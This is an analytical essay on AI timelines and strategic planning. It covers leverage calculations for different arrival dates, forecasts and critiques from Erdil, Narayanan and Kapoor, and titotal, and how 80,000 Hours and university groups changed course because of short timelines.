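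- consider approaches that couldn't work in today's world, and rely less on ones that fit its details;
- be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments;
- avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late;
- spend less time on daily AI news.

This uncertainty about 2035 also counts against some slow projects. A plan built around one company or one government could easily be useless by then. The case for planning for late dates is therefore strongest for things that remain useful in many circumstances, such as trained people, trusted institutions and basic research, which make up most of Ord's list. It is weaker for a detailed policy proposal that nobody could enact before 2035.

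### What success is worth at different dates

The book calculation assumes that success is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Forethought dropped this assumption in its January 2026 note on leverage, which it called rough. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- By the end of 2027: one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, and AI then improves rapidly, mostly through better software. Governments have no binding treaties on transformative AI. The safety community has plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
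- By the end of 2035: the United States probably still leads, though China may have overtaken it. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and AI improves less abruptly after the automation of research.
- By the end of 2045: China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had 20 more years to work out a strategy, and people may be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour before anything much more capable exists.

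People can then improve the long-term future in two ways. They can make an AI takeover less likely, which the note calls takeover impact, or improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, which it calls trajectory impact. Preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup is an example of trajectory impact. Each is a product:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

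trajectory impact = improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Most arguments about leverage, including the one from danger, are about how much people can reduce the risk. The formula for takeover impact also includes the value of a future without AI takeover. To estimate that value, two contributors, Mia and Will, broke it into four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability assumes success in the rows above it.

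| Chance of (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
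| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one according to Mia, and 54% more according to Will, which the note rounds to 30–50%. The 2035 future is also worth more than the 2045 one, by 93% for Mia and 58% for Will, or roughly 55–90%. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would reduce the 93% to about 75% but leave the ranking the same.

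The first row shows why the middle date, 2035, does well. For 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country and, if it does, a 22% chance of a coup, for a risk of about 19%. China has a 10% chance of gaining such an advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance that power becomes extremely concentrated, which adds 5%. By 2035 the risk from the United States falls to about 5% because the world is better prepared, but the risk from China rises to 15%. The total is only about four percentage points lower than in 2027, and it rises again by 2045.

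The note names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the future on short timelines. Yet most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two probabilities, about values and reflection. With only the first two, the 2035 future would be worth just 4% more by Mia's estimates and 6% more by Will's. The values probability partly reflects less extreme concentration of power, for instance among 100 people, but Mia calls the figures for both values and reflection "illegible guesses", and Will feels particularly unsure about the last one. The note says that estimates made on another day could easily have put 2027 first, so its 30–50% figure is better treated as an example of how to do the calculation than as a measurement.

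### Why direct workers and funders get different advice

The formula for takeover impact gives a simple test of when someone should still favour early dates. Their work has more leverage on the 2027 timeline if:

risk reduction on the 2027 timeline ÷ risk reduction on the 2035 timeline > value of the 2035 future ÷ value of the 2027 future

The right-hand side is between about 1.3 and 1.5. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research became fully automated in 2035 should therefore favour planning for 2027 if they could reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points with automation arriving that year.

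Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly pass this test. If AI comes soon, capable people will be scarce, since nobody can train many new ones in time. A funder, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, but could build up organisations gradually over ten. It might also be able to hire huge numbers of human-level AI researchers if progress were slow enough to leave time. The note therefore advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

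Money saved for later can also grow. By the note's estimate, the effective altruism community, whose members fund and staff much of AI safety, has historically grown 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size over the eight years between the first two scenarios. But many safety donors hold shares in leading AI companies, which, according to the note, are more likely to crash or fall behind if AI takes longer. A funder saving for 2035 should therefore be wary of keeping its money in AI shares, because they may lose their value in the scenario it is saving for.

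The test leaves out how likely each date is, a limitation stated in the note. To include it, a planner multiplies the threshold by the odds of the later date against the earlier one, as in the foundation example. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely as the 2027 one would need to achieve about 4 to 4.5 times as much risk reduction in 2027 as in 2035 to justify focusing on 2027. For someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely, the threshold falls below one half, so even funders might focus on 2027 if they could find anything useful to fund. These two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of nine, a far larger effect than that of any of the note's estimates about the value of the future.

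For trajectory impact, the note tentatively recommends even later dates, such as 2045. Work to improve the future matters only if AI doesn't take over first, and avoiding takeover is more likely on longer timelines. If the chance of avoiding it is 50% with early arrival and 90% with late arrival, the same improvement has 1.8 times the expected value in the late case. Whether people could achieve the same improvement is less clear. They would understand the problems better by 2045, but safety researchers currently have close ties to the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government or Chinese project.

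### Dividing the work

Ord proposes that individuals specialise while the community as a whole makes sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. Someone who can do useful work this year should carry on with it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

A community can easily end up with the wrong mix of work even if all its members reason well. If everyone reads the same forecast and picks the kind of work with the highest expected value, they may all pick the same kind, even though the first few people to work on the neglected kind would do more good. To avoid this, people need to know what others are already doing. Career advisers and funders can find that out more easily than a student choosing a course, and Ord addresses his advice about the overall mix partly to them.

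Forethought's examples include detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques, for early dates, and support for politicians now running for state or junior national office and for AI safety research in China, for later ones. Some projects could matter at almost any date. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it. A moratorium would be valuable if superintelligence were otherwise a year away, and if it were further off, a campaign for one could continue for decades.

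One reader of Ord's essay accepted broad timelines but disagreed that the community was already hedging well against early arrival. The reader thought too many people were trying to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and too few were trying to delay transformative AI. Alignment research is less likely to succeed if there is less time for it, which makes delay more attractive by comparison. The reader had also seen almost no research on how to solve other problems if AI came soon, and the best answer they could think of was to pause AI development.

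Ord's evidence doesn't rule this out. He observed many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones, but he admitted that the full range of the community's work is hard to know. Pleas are also little evidence of whether the work would succeed. A thousand researchers could be working on projects due to finish in 2027 and still provide little hedge if those projects wouldn't prevent a disaster that year.

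Mowshowitz applies a stricter test. He rejects any plan that assumes the decisive events will come later than 2027, and any plan that depends on their happening in 2027 and has no fallback. As of November 2026, he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, the community's preparations for early arrival are weaker than one would expect from the number of people working on them, and it most needs a way to gain time.

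## The case for discounting near dates and building slowly

Ord, Greenblatt and Mowshowitz disagree about how to divide the work, but all three think the chance that advanced AI arrives within a few years is high enough to plan around. Other writers give near dates much less weight. Ege Erdil expects full automation of remote work in about 2045. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to take decades to absorb AI however fast the technology improves. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal offers no date but objects to the modelling behind the near dates.

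### Erdil's revenue trend

No benchmark measures how much of the world's remote work AI could do, so Erdil extrapolated revenue instead in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He estimated that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home, and assumed that the AI industry would earn roughly that much once it had automated all that work. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. That spending would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion, which would take seven or eight years at Nvidia's past rate of growth.

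Erdil doubted that the growth would last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year during the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate of AI revenue falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes eight and a half years, and all seven take 26. A fairly mild slowdown can therefore push the date back by decades. He still gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

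Erdil reached a similar date by counting chips. At the end of 2024, all Nvidia's data-centre chips combined had about as much computing power as four million human brains, on his estimate of 10^15 operations per second for each brain. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the workers it replaces, and on current price trends the world could afford that in about 20 years. AI workers have an advantage over people because a company can train one model and run many copies. But they already had that advantage in 2025, when a top-end chip earned only about $10,000 a year, close to the world's average output per person.

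Many short timelines depend on AI speeding up AI research long before it automates the rest of the economy. Erdil thought shortages of chips and real-world data would prevent this. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in the stock of chips. He called his arguments on this point "not very strong".

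Erdil does expect AI to transform the economy eventually. He and Tamay Besiroglu, who appeared together on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, think the economy will double every year after full automation, and they founded a company, Mechanize, to bring that automation about. His forecast has also moved closer. In *AI Timelines*, his 2023 exchange with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median was 40 years away. By April 2025, his median for a nearly identical milestone was 20 years away, so the expected date had moved about 18 years earlier in less than two years.

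### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a normal technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and people's use of those products. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

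AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

This argument doesn't require AI models to be weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not much evidence against it.

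They also reject the planning rule of multiplying probability by leverage. They think forecasters have nothing for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe that compares to an insurer's records of past car crashes or a poker player's knowledge of the deck. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one safeguard fails.

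Most of these measures would be useful on any timeline. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously favour releasing models openly, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Recommending this involves a judgement about how likely superintelligence is, even without putting a number on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor discount near dates for mass unemployment but not for cyberattacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since a criminal can use a new AI tool without first reorganising a company. They estimate that restricting the best models delays wide access to similar abilities by a few months at most. They therefore want governments to quickly improve the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and the screening of orders for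 synthetic DNA.

Their most recent statements allow more for the possibility of sudden change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he thinks no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, that will test regularly for signs of self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. Their attention to self-improvement narrows the disagreement with Lifland and colleagues, whose November forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development.

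### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027* came with a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. titotal described this as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied the main estimates. The simpler of the model's two versions works like this:

1. It starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes.
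2. Each forecaster chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years.
3. The model extends the horizon into the future. It gives roughly 40% probability to an exponential curve, on which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and roughly 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
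4. It then brings the date forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, and an infinite number of them add up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The formula, with t in months, is:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
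|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or about five working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

On this curve, AI passes any finite threshold within 45 months, whatever its starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

METR had measured only 11 models, which is too little data to support such an odd curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to those points about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Someone who later wrote *The practical value of flawed models* had also distrusted the superexponential curve, and set its probability to about zero when trying the simulation independently.

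titotal then ran the model's fourth step backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3–30%. The step also applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" runs accelerated.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the more complicated version of the model, which starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation ran on dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of using that curve.

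Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model, and agreed to explain that their RE-Bench dates involved judgement. They also dropped one argument for acceleration, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays would make recent progress look faster than it was.

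They defended the rest. They argued that a forecaster should include important factors even without data on them, and adjust the results by judgement. They thought acceleration was plausible because an AI that can do 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills to do 1,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require many. They also thought their model was the least bad one available, and asked what titotal would use instead.

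At first they doubted that the critique would move their median much. A longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reported that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's estimates. This roughly doubled the time between the scenario's publication and the median date, from 28 months to 55.

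titotal therefore showed that the model was unreliable, but not that the early date was wrong. Lifland's revised models still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague had come closer to titotal's view of the method. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they wrote that it had "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon full coding automation requires, and because people disagree strongly about how far the trend should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

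### What urgency costs

titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions on the basis of such models, and advised them to avoid plans that would backfire if the forecast were wrong. Narayanan gave an example in his 2026 talk. Someone who expects AI to replace everyone within a few years may try to get rich first and stop learning. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, that person will have wasted what Narayanan considers perhaps the best time in history to build skills.

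Urgency can also erode trust. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that opponents of the AI safety movement came together in 2024, largely during the fight over California's AI safety bill. They included companies protecting their profits and scholars who thought the state was restricting people's freedom because of a danger it hadn't shown to be real. Campaigners who expect catastrophe in two years might accept making such enemies, but doing so is more damaging for those who expect to need new laws for the next twenty.

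There is less evidence that urgency exhausts people, but a simple calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose AI arrives in either two years or ten, with the same 25% chance of early arrival and sixfold leverage as in the foundation example. A researcher can work 30% harder for the first two years, at some risk of burning out and leaving the field. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the risk of burnout is below about 22%, or about 52% if the chance of early arrival is 50%. People who are confident of a near date can therefore justify a pace that would be too risky for others.

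Building resilience is slow public work that is easy to neglect in a hurry. It requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is bad at this. They think this weakness makes emergency powers over a few AI companies look attractive. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking instead, which would also help with later technologies. This is good advice if there are ten years to follow it, but it gives little help to someone who expects the decisive events before the next budget.

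Some sceptics about near dates would keep the same priorities. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, expected language models to level off but thought a later date made no difference to AI safety. Lunt compared the delay to learning that a gunman will shoot you in 15 minutes instead of five. The comparison works for deciding whether to act, but someone with 15 minutes might well choose a different way to escape than someone with five.

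### What 2026 overtook and what it left open

AI's progress in software has exceeded several of these expectations. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI was having a modest effect on real software engineering, and Lunt predicted that it would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. By early 2026, Greenblatt had found in Redwood Research's review that AI could often complete massive software tasks when the results were easy to check. The AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

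Erdil had not expected AI progress to speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which contradicts that expectation. A doubling is still far below the tenfold acceleration he thought unlikely.

titotal had sketched six possible curves without endorsing any. One continued METR's long-run trend, with the horizon doubling every seven months. That now looks too slow, since by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. But a steady doubling every four months is still exponential growth, so the faster pace does not settle the argument about the superexponential curve.

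It is less clear whether AI can handle messy work. The presenter of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* called the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and research planning (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. A colleague's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed at every task, though it covered fewer tasks. In STABL's first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

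Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They expect AI to be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They don't count a small gift to charity as such an act, so an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction.

The evidence so far best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, despite Amodei's warnings of a white-collar "bloodbath". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, also conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But people with short timelines expect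 AI companies to automate their own research before most employers change much. Little change in the labour market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against them, since automating AI research requires only one company to adopt the technology fully, rather than the millions needed to transform the economy.

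## What short timelines changed in organisations and in the training of students

80,000 Hours has publicly documented, in unusual detail, how short timelines changed its work. In early 2025 it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go safely. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but had continued to research careers in other areas, such as factory farming and nuclear security.

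80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons for the change. AGI could plausibly arrive soon, and much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. People could still influence it, because governments had not yet settled the laws and norms around it. And 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people do so. The first two reasons are about timing, so 80,000 Hours attributes the change to short timelines. In the original announcement on the EA Forum, it supported its date for AGI with Metaculus forecasts, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models, and the views of people at leading AI companies. It also called the new strategy a bet that might not pay off.

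Some programmes changed much more than others. The staff described their tentative plans in 80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*:

| Programme | Before | Plan from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | New articles on many problems | New articles only on topics that bear on AI |
| Podcast | About 40% of episodes on AI | About 80% |
| Advising | Already favoured people interested in its top problems, especially AI | A higher bar for everyone else |
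| Job board | Staff chose the listings in every area | More automated selection, and probably fewer jobs, in global health, climate and animal welfare |
| Headhunting | Already focused on AI | No change |

The staff interpreted "bear on AI" broadly, so an article on engineered pandemics would still qualify if AI made them more likely. 80,000 Hours also kept its old articles online, along with a general career guide that teaches readers to compare problems for themselves. It largely stopped investigating careers unrelated to AI, and did less to build the wider effective altruism community.

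Short timelines had influenced 80,000 Hours before this. It launched a headhunting service in 2018, paused it in January 2021 when early data suggested that advising was better value, and restarted it in 2023. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it restarted the service because it knew more candidates, there were more jobs to fill, and it had come to think transformative AI was likelier to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. By the time of the review, staff had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 hires to which a search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches.

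The 2025 strategy also called for a faster culture and more automation. One early result was a headhunting tool built on language models, which cut the human work in a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, by early 2026 the team had shifted its effort from fully automated searches to searches by people with AI assistance, because a few excellent searches for the most important employers seemed worth more than many good ones.

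80,000 Hours kept expanding even though it expected AGI soon. It had about 24 full-time staff and contractors in 2022, 37 in 2024 and 50 staff by early 2026. In May 2026, *80 000 hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* (Koehler, 2026) advertised eight more positions. New staff take time to find and train, so this hiring makes most sense if the organisation expects at least a few more years of useful work.

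### What newcomers lost

Many replies to the announcement came from people who accepted that AI was important. One of them, who worked on AI full time, thought a central organisation shouldn't concentrate on one problem when it was so uncertain which mattered most. They cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have joined if the movement hadn't worked on their top cause. Others wanted a separate organisation for AI careers, so that the existing one could keep its reputation for broad advice.

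University organisers had a more practical objection. At the end of an introductory course, the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago used to ask students to apply for career advice from 80,000 Hours. One organiser said the group would probably stop, because it had presented the service as useful for every kind of career. In *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, BiologyTranslated described what such a student might lose, having moved from clinical medicine to a career in preventing pandemics because of the long list of problems on the site.

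Staff of 80,000 Hours replied that the old website didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was, and that they owed readers an honest account of their views. They had considered a second website but thought it would take too long to build. One reader agreed about honesty, and would rather the advisers stated any strong views about where people should work than merely appeared open.

The 80,000 Hours site has changed less than the critics feared. In September 2026, the menus on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems. Someone in BiologyTranslated's position could therefore still find such a list, though much of what it links to will slowly go out of date.

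The published results mostly measure activity. The new video team's first long film, about *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the 2025 review. A later survey of 91 employers found around 181 new placements through the job board, but some employers reported more weak applicants than in 2024. 80,000 Hours warned that it had framed its review more positively than it would have framed a longer one. None of these figures can be compared with the careers in other fields that the organisation would have encouraged under its old strategy.

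A 2024 survey of the effective altruism community provides a baseline for one of the costs. In it, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. If that share falls sharply among people who joined after 2025, the critics will have been right that the new focus closes off a common way into the community. It would still be hard to tell how much good the missing newcomers would have done.

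### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong. These might concern the likely course of AI or how much the organisation was achieving. One commenter asked for a firmer, public commitment to return to the old focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or if models still failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The commenter hoped this would reassure people who worked on other problems that the change could be reversed.

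A public threshold would have been useful, because an organisation that has hired dozens of people to work on AI will find it hard to conclude that it should work on something else. But benchmarks alone make poor triggers, because a model can pass a test without being able to do the work the test was meant to represent. The plan might therefore continue after the reason for it had gone.

Until January 2026, the 80,000 Hours strategy page said that "AGI by 2030" was plausible. It now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gives neither period a probability above 50%.

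That footnote is compatible with very different forecasts. Someone who gives 20% to arrival by 2030 and 25% to the following five years has a median after 2035, while someone who gives 40% and 45% for the same periods has a median in the early 2030s. Since "plausible" never meant "likely", the new wording isn't an admission that a prediction failed. It shows that the strategy could still hold if the date were later, which is reasonable for an organisation that gives advice about whole careers. But if a change of several years doesn't affect the plan, it is more important for readers to know what would change it.

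In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks would exist "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. This later date does not mean that the staff's forecast had slipped from 2030 to 2035 and then to 2040. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen conservative dates so that the document would not age quickly, and they asked readers not to treat it as their current view. The organisation also wrote that it would change its strategy if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gave no threshold.

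By October, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd had publicly moved in the other direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and decided that he had underestimated the rate of progress. This was his own opinion, and the strategy page kept its later wording. 80,000 Hours had softened its date only months before Todd and several leading forecasters concluded that they had underestimated progress.

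### Organisations that made other choices

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded to the 80,000 Hours announcement by keeping its own strategy, evidently because it has a different job, which is to support the wider community. It takes what it calls a "principles-first" approach, teaching people how to compare problems instead of steering them towards one. The chief of staff to Zach Robinson, who heads the centre, agreed that reducing risks from AI was critically important and that organisations should respond to new information. But the centre thought it could do the most good by steadily increasing the number of people who apply those principles.

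The founders of STABL, a new institute, expect AI to change society slowly, but they set it up to test for AI self-improvement in case they are wrong about the pace.

Several programmes that opened in 2026 would make sense if timelines are short. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for between six weeks and six months. It also lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. Short timelines would be a good reason to recruit people who already have most of the skills they need. But senior professionals can rarely leave their jobs for years, whatever the timelines, so the design of these programmes alone is weak evidence of what their founders expect.

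By one account, few organisations have changed enough. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wrote in November that the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slowed development. He thought most people in non-technical AI safety work were following plans that were unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He wanted them to press AI companies or California's government for a pause or a much slower pace, and to lobby in Washington if a major incident occurred. He recommended that technical workers outside the companies measure AI progress and gather evidence of risk to help make a pause possible.

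Jurkovic's claim about what most people are doing is an impression that he did not support with a count, but it fits the hiring at 80,000 Hours and the continued existence of year-long training schemes. It also shows how quickly the timeframe for an urgent plan can shrink. At the start of 2025, organisers who took short timelines very seriously were still advising students to aim for results within two or three years.

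### University groups on a deadline

That advice appeared in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, whose author had collected ideas at a three-day workshop for student organisers in Berkeley. It cites a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave even odds of AI being able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. By then, the strategy argues, AI would be doing the safety research and human researchers would be largely obsolete. Anyone recruiting and training people for the field was therefore working to a deadline. It recommends that groups should:

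- concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years, and approach professors in relevant fields;
- run selective training programmes and small gatherings in preference to large events;
- let organisers who do useful research protect their time for it;
- direct technically able students towards governance if they couldn't contribute to technical research within three years;
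- train successors and write down how the group works.

AI governance appeals to people short of time because the field is young, so newcomers have less to read. Under this strategy, students would answer a government's public request for comments on AI policy, treating one to three of its questions as a research project, perhaps supervised by a professor. This would test whether they like policy work, and officials might use their answers.

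Everything else on the list assumes short timelines, and the succession plan is a hedge in case that forecast is wrong. The strategy points out that timelines might be longer than its readers think, that capable new students arrive every year, and that finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has closed. Writing transition notes takes a few hours a term, which is little effort to avoid the shortage of trained people that would follow if groups closed in 2026 and AI arrived in the late 2030s.

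The case for preferring graduate students was weaker. One commenter pointed out that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the field's best work, and thought undergraduates would often be more promising even over two years. The author welcomed this, since undergraduates are easier to recruit. The commenter's view is plausible in a field where a newcomer can reach the frontier quickly, but famous examples of young researchers are weak evidence about the average undergraduate.

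Other organisers defended undergraduate programmes by assuming longer timelines. An organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a first research experience helped beginners get their first job in AI safety about a year sooner. They would still need more than three years in total to reach a good research organisation. Greenblatt forecasts even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years, which gives such a student a somewhat better than even chance of reaching one before that happens. The Chicago organiser admitted giving short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers did, and suspected that this was why the argument seemed attractive.

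### What organising costs the organiser

Another commenter on the strategy regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club in college, because it had left them less time to build skills. They believed their direct work had since achieved far more than the club. They advised organisers with shortening timelines to consider putting their own careers first.

If AI will make human researchers obsolete on a fixed date, students who organise lose more than it seems. Spending a year running a club delays the rest of a student's career by a year, so the year of research they lose is the last one before that date, when they would have been most skilled.

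Suppose that lost year would have produced 1 unit of good. The club brings in two people who would not otherwise have joined the field, and each needs three years of training before doing 1 unit of good a year. If the deadline falls in three years, the club achieves nothing. If it falls in five, the two recruits do a total of 4 units of good. Running the club is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a five-year deadline is above 25%. If the club brings in only one recruit for every two years of organising, the required chance rises to 100%.

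The result depends mainly on how many members would have found the field anyway, which organisers can seldom observe. The commenter's regret is a single case, though the strategy similarly notes that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organisers' own. That could be because running a group is good training, or equally because the students who volunteer to run one were already the most committed.

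The strategy's two-to-three-year period ends during 2027, so organisers can soon check its results. They could find out where the members they selected in 2025 are working and compare them with applicants they narrowly turned away. A list of successful alumni would be much less informative without that comparison.

### Whether to start a PhD

For many students, the hardest decision is whether to spend five or six years on a doctorate. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who did early work on the diffusion models behind many image generators, spoke to young scientists at Stanford University in June 2026. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he told them that AGI might arrive within three years and that they should stop treating a PhD, a postdoc and then tenure as the safe route. A researcher might spend two years on a result and then see a new model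 match it from a single prompt.

His case rests on the growth of computing power. The amount used to train the largest models rose about ten-million-fold in a decade, or roughly five-fold a year. He suggested that computing power could be about 10,000 times greater in 2030 than in 2025. This is a little optimistic, since five-fold growth for five years gives a factor of about 3,000, but either figure would be an enormous change within the length of one doctorate.

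According to Huxiu, Sohl-Dickstein advised students to choose research that becomes more valuable as AI improves. He recommended working on AI safety, interpretability or policy, or applying AI to science. He uses Anthropic's model Claude every day to write code, draw graphs and look for errors, but he told students not to let it write their first drafts, because writing is how they think. The report doesn't say he told everyone to leave university, and a student could follow most of this advice while doing a PhD.

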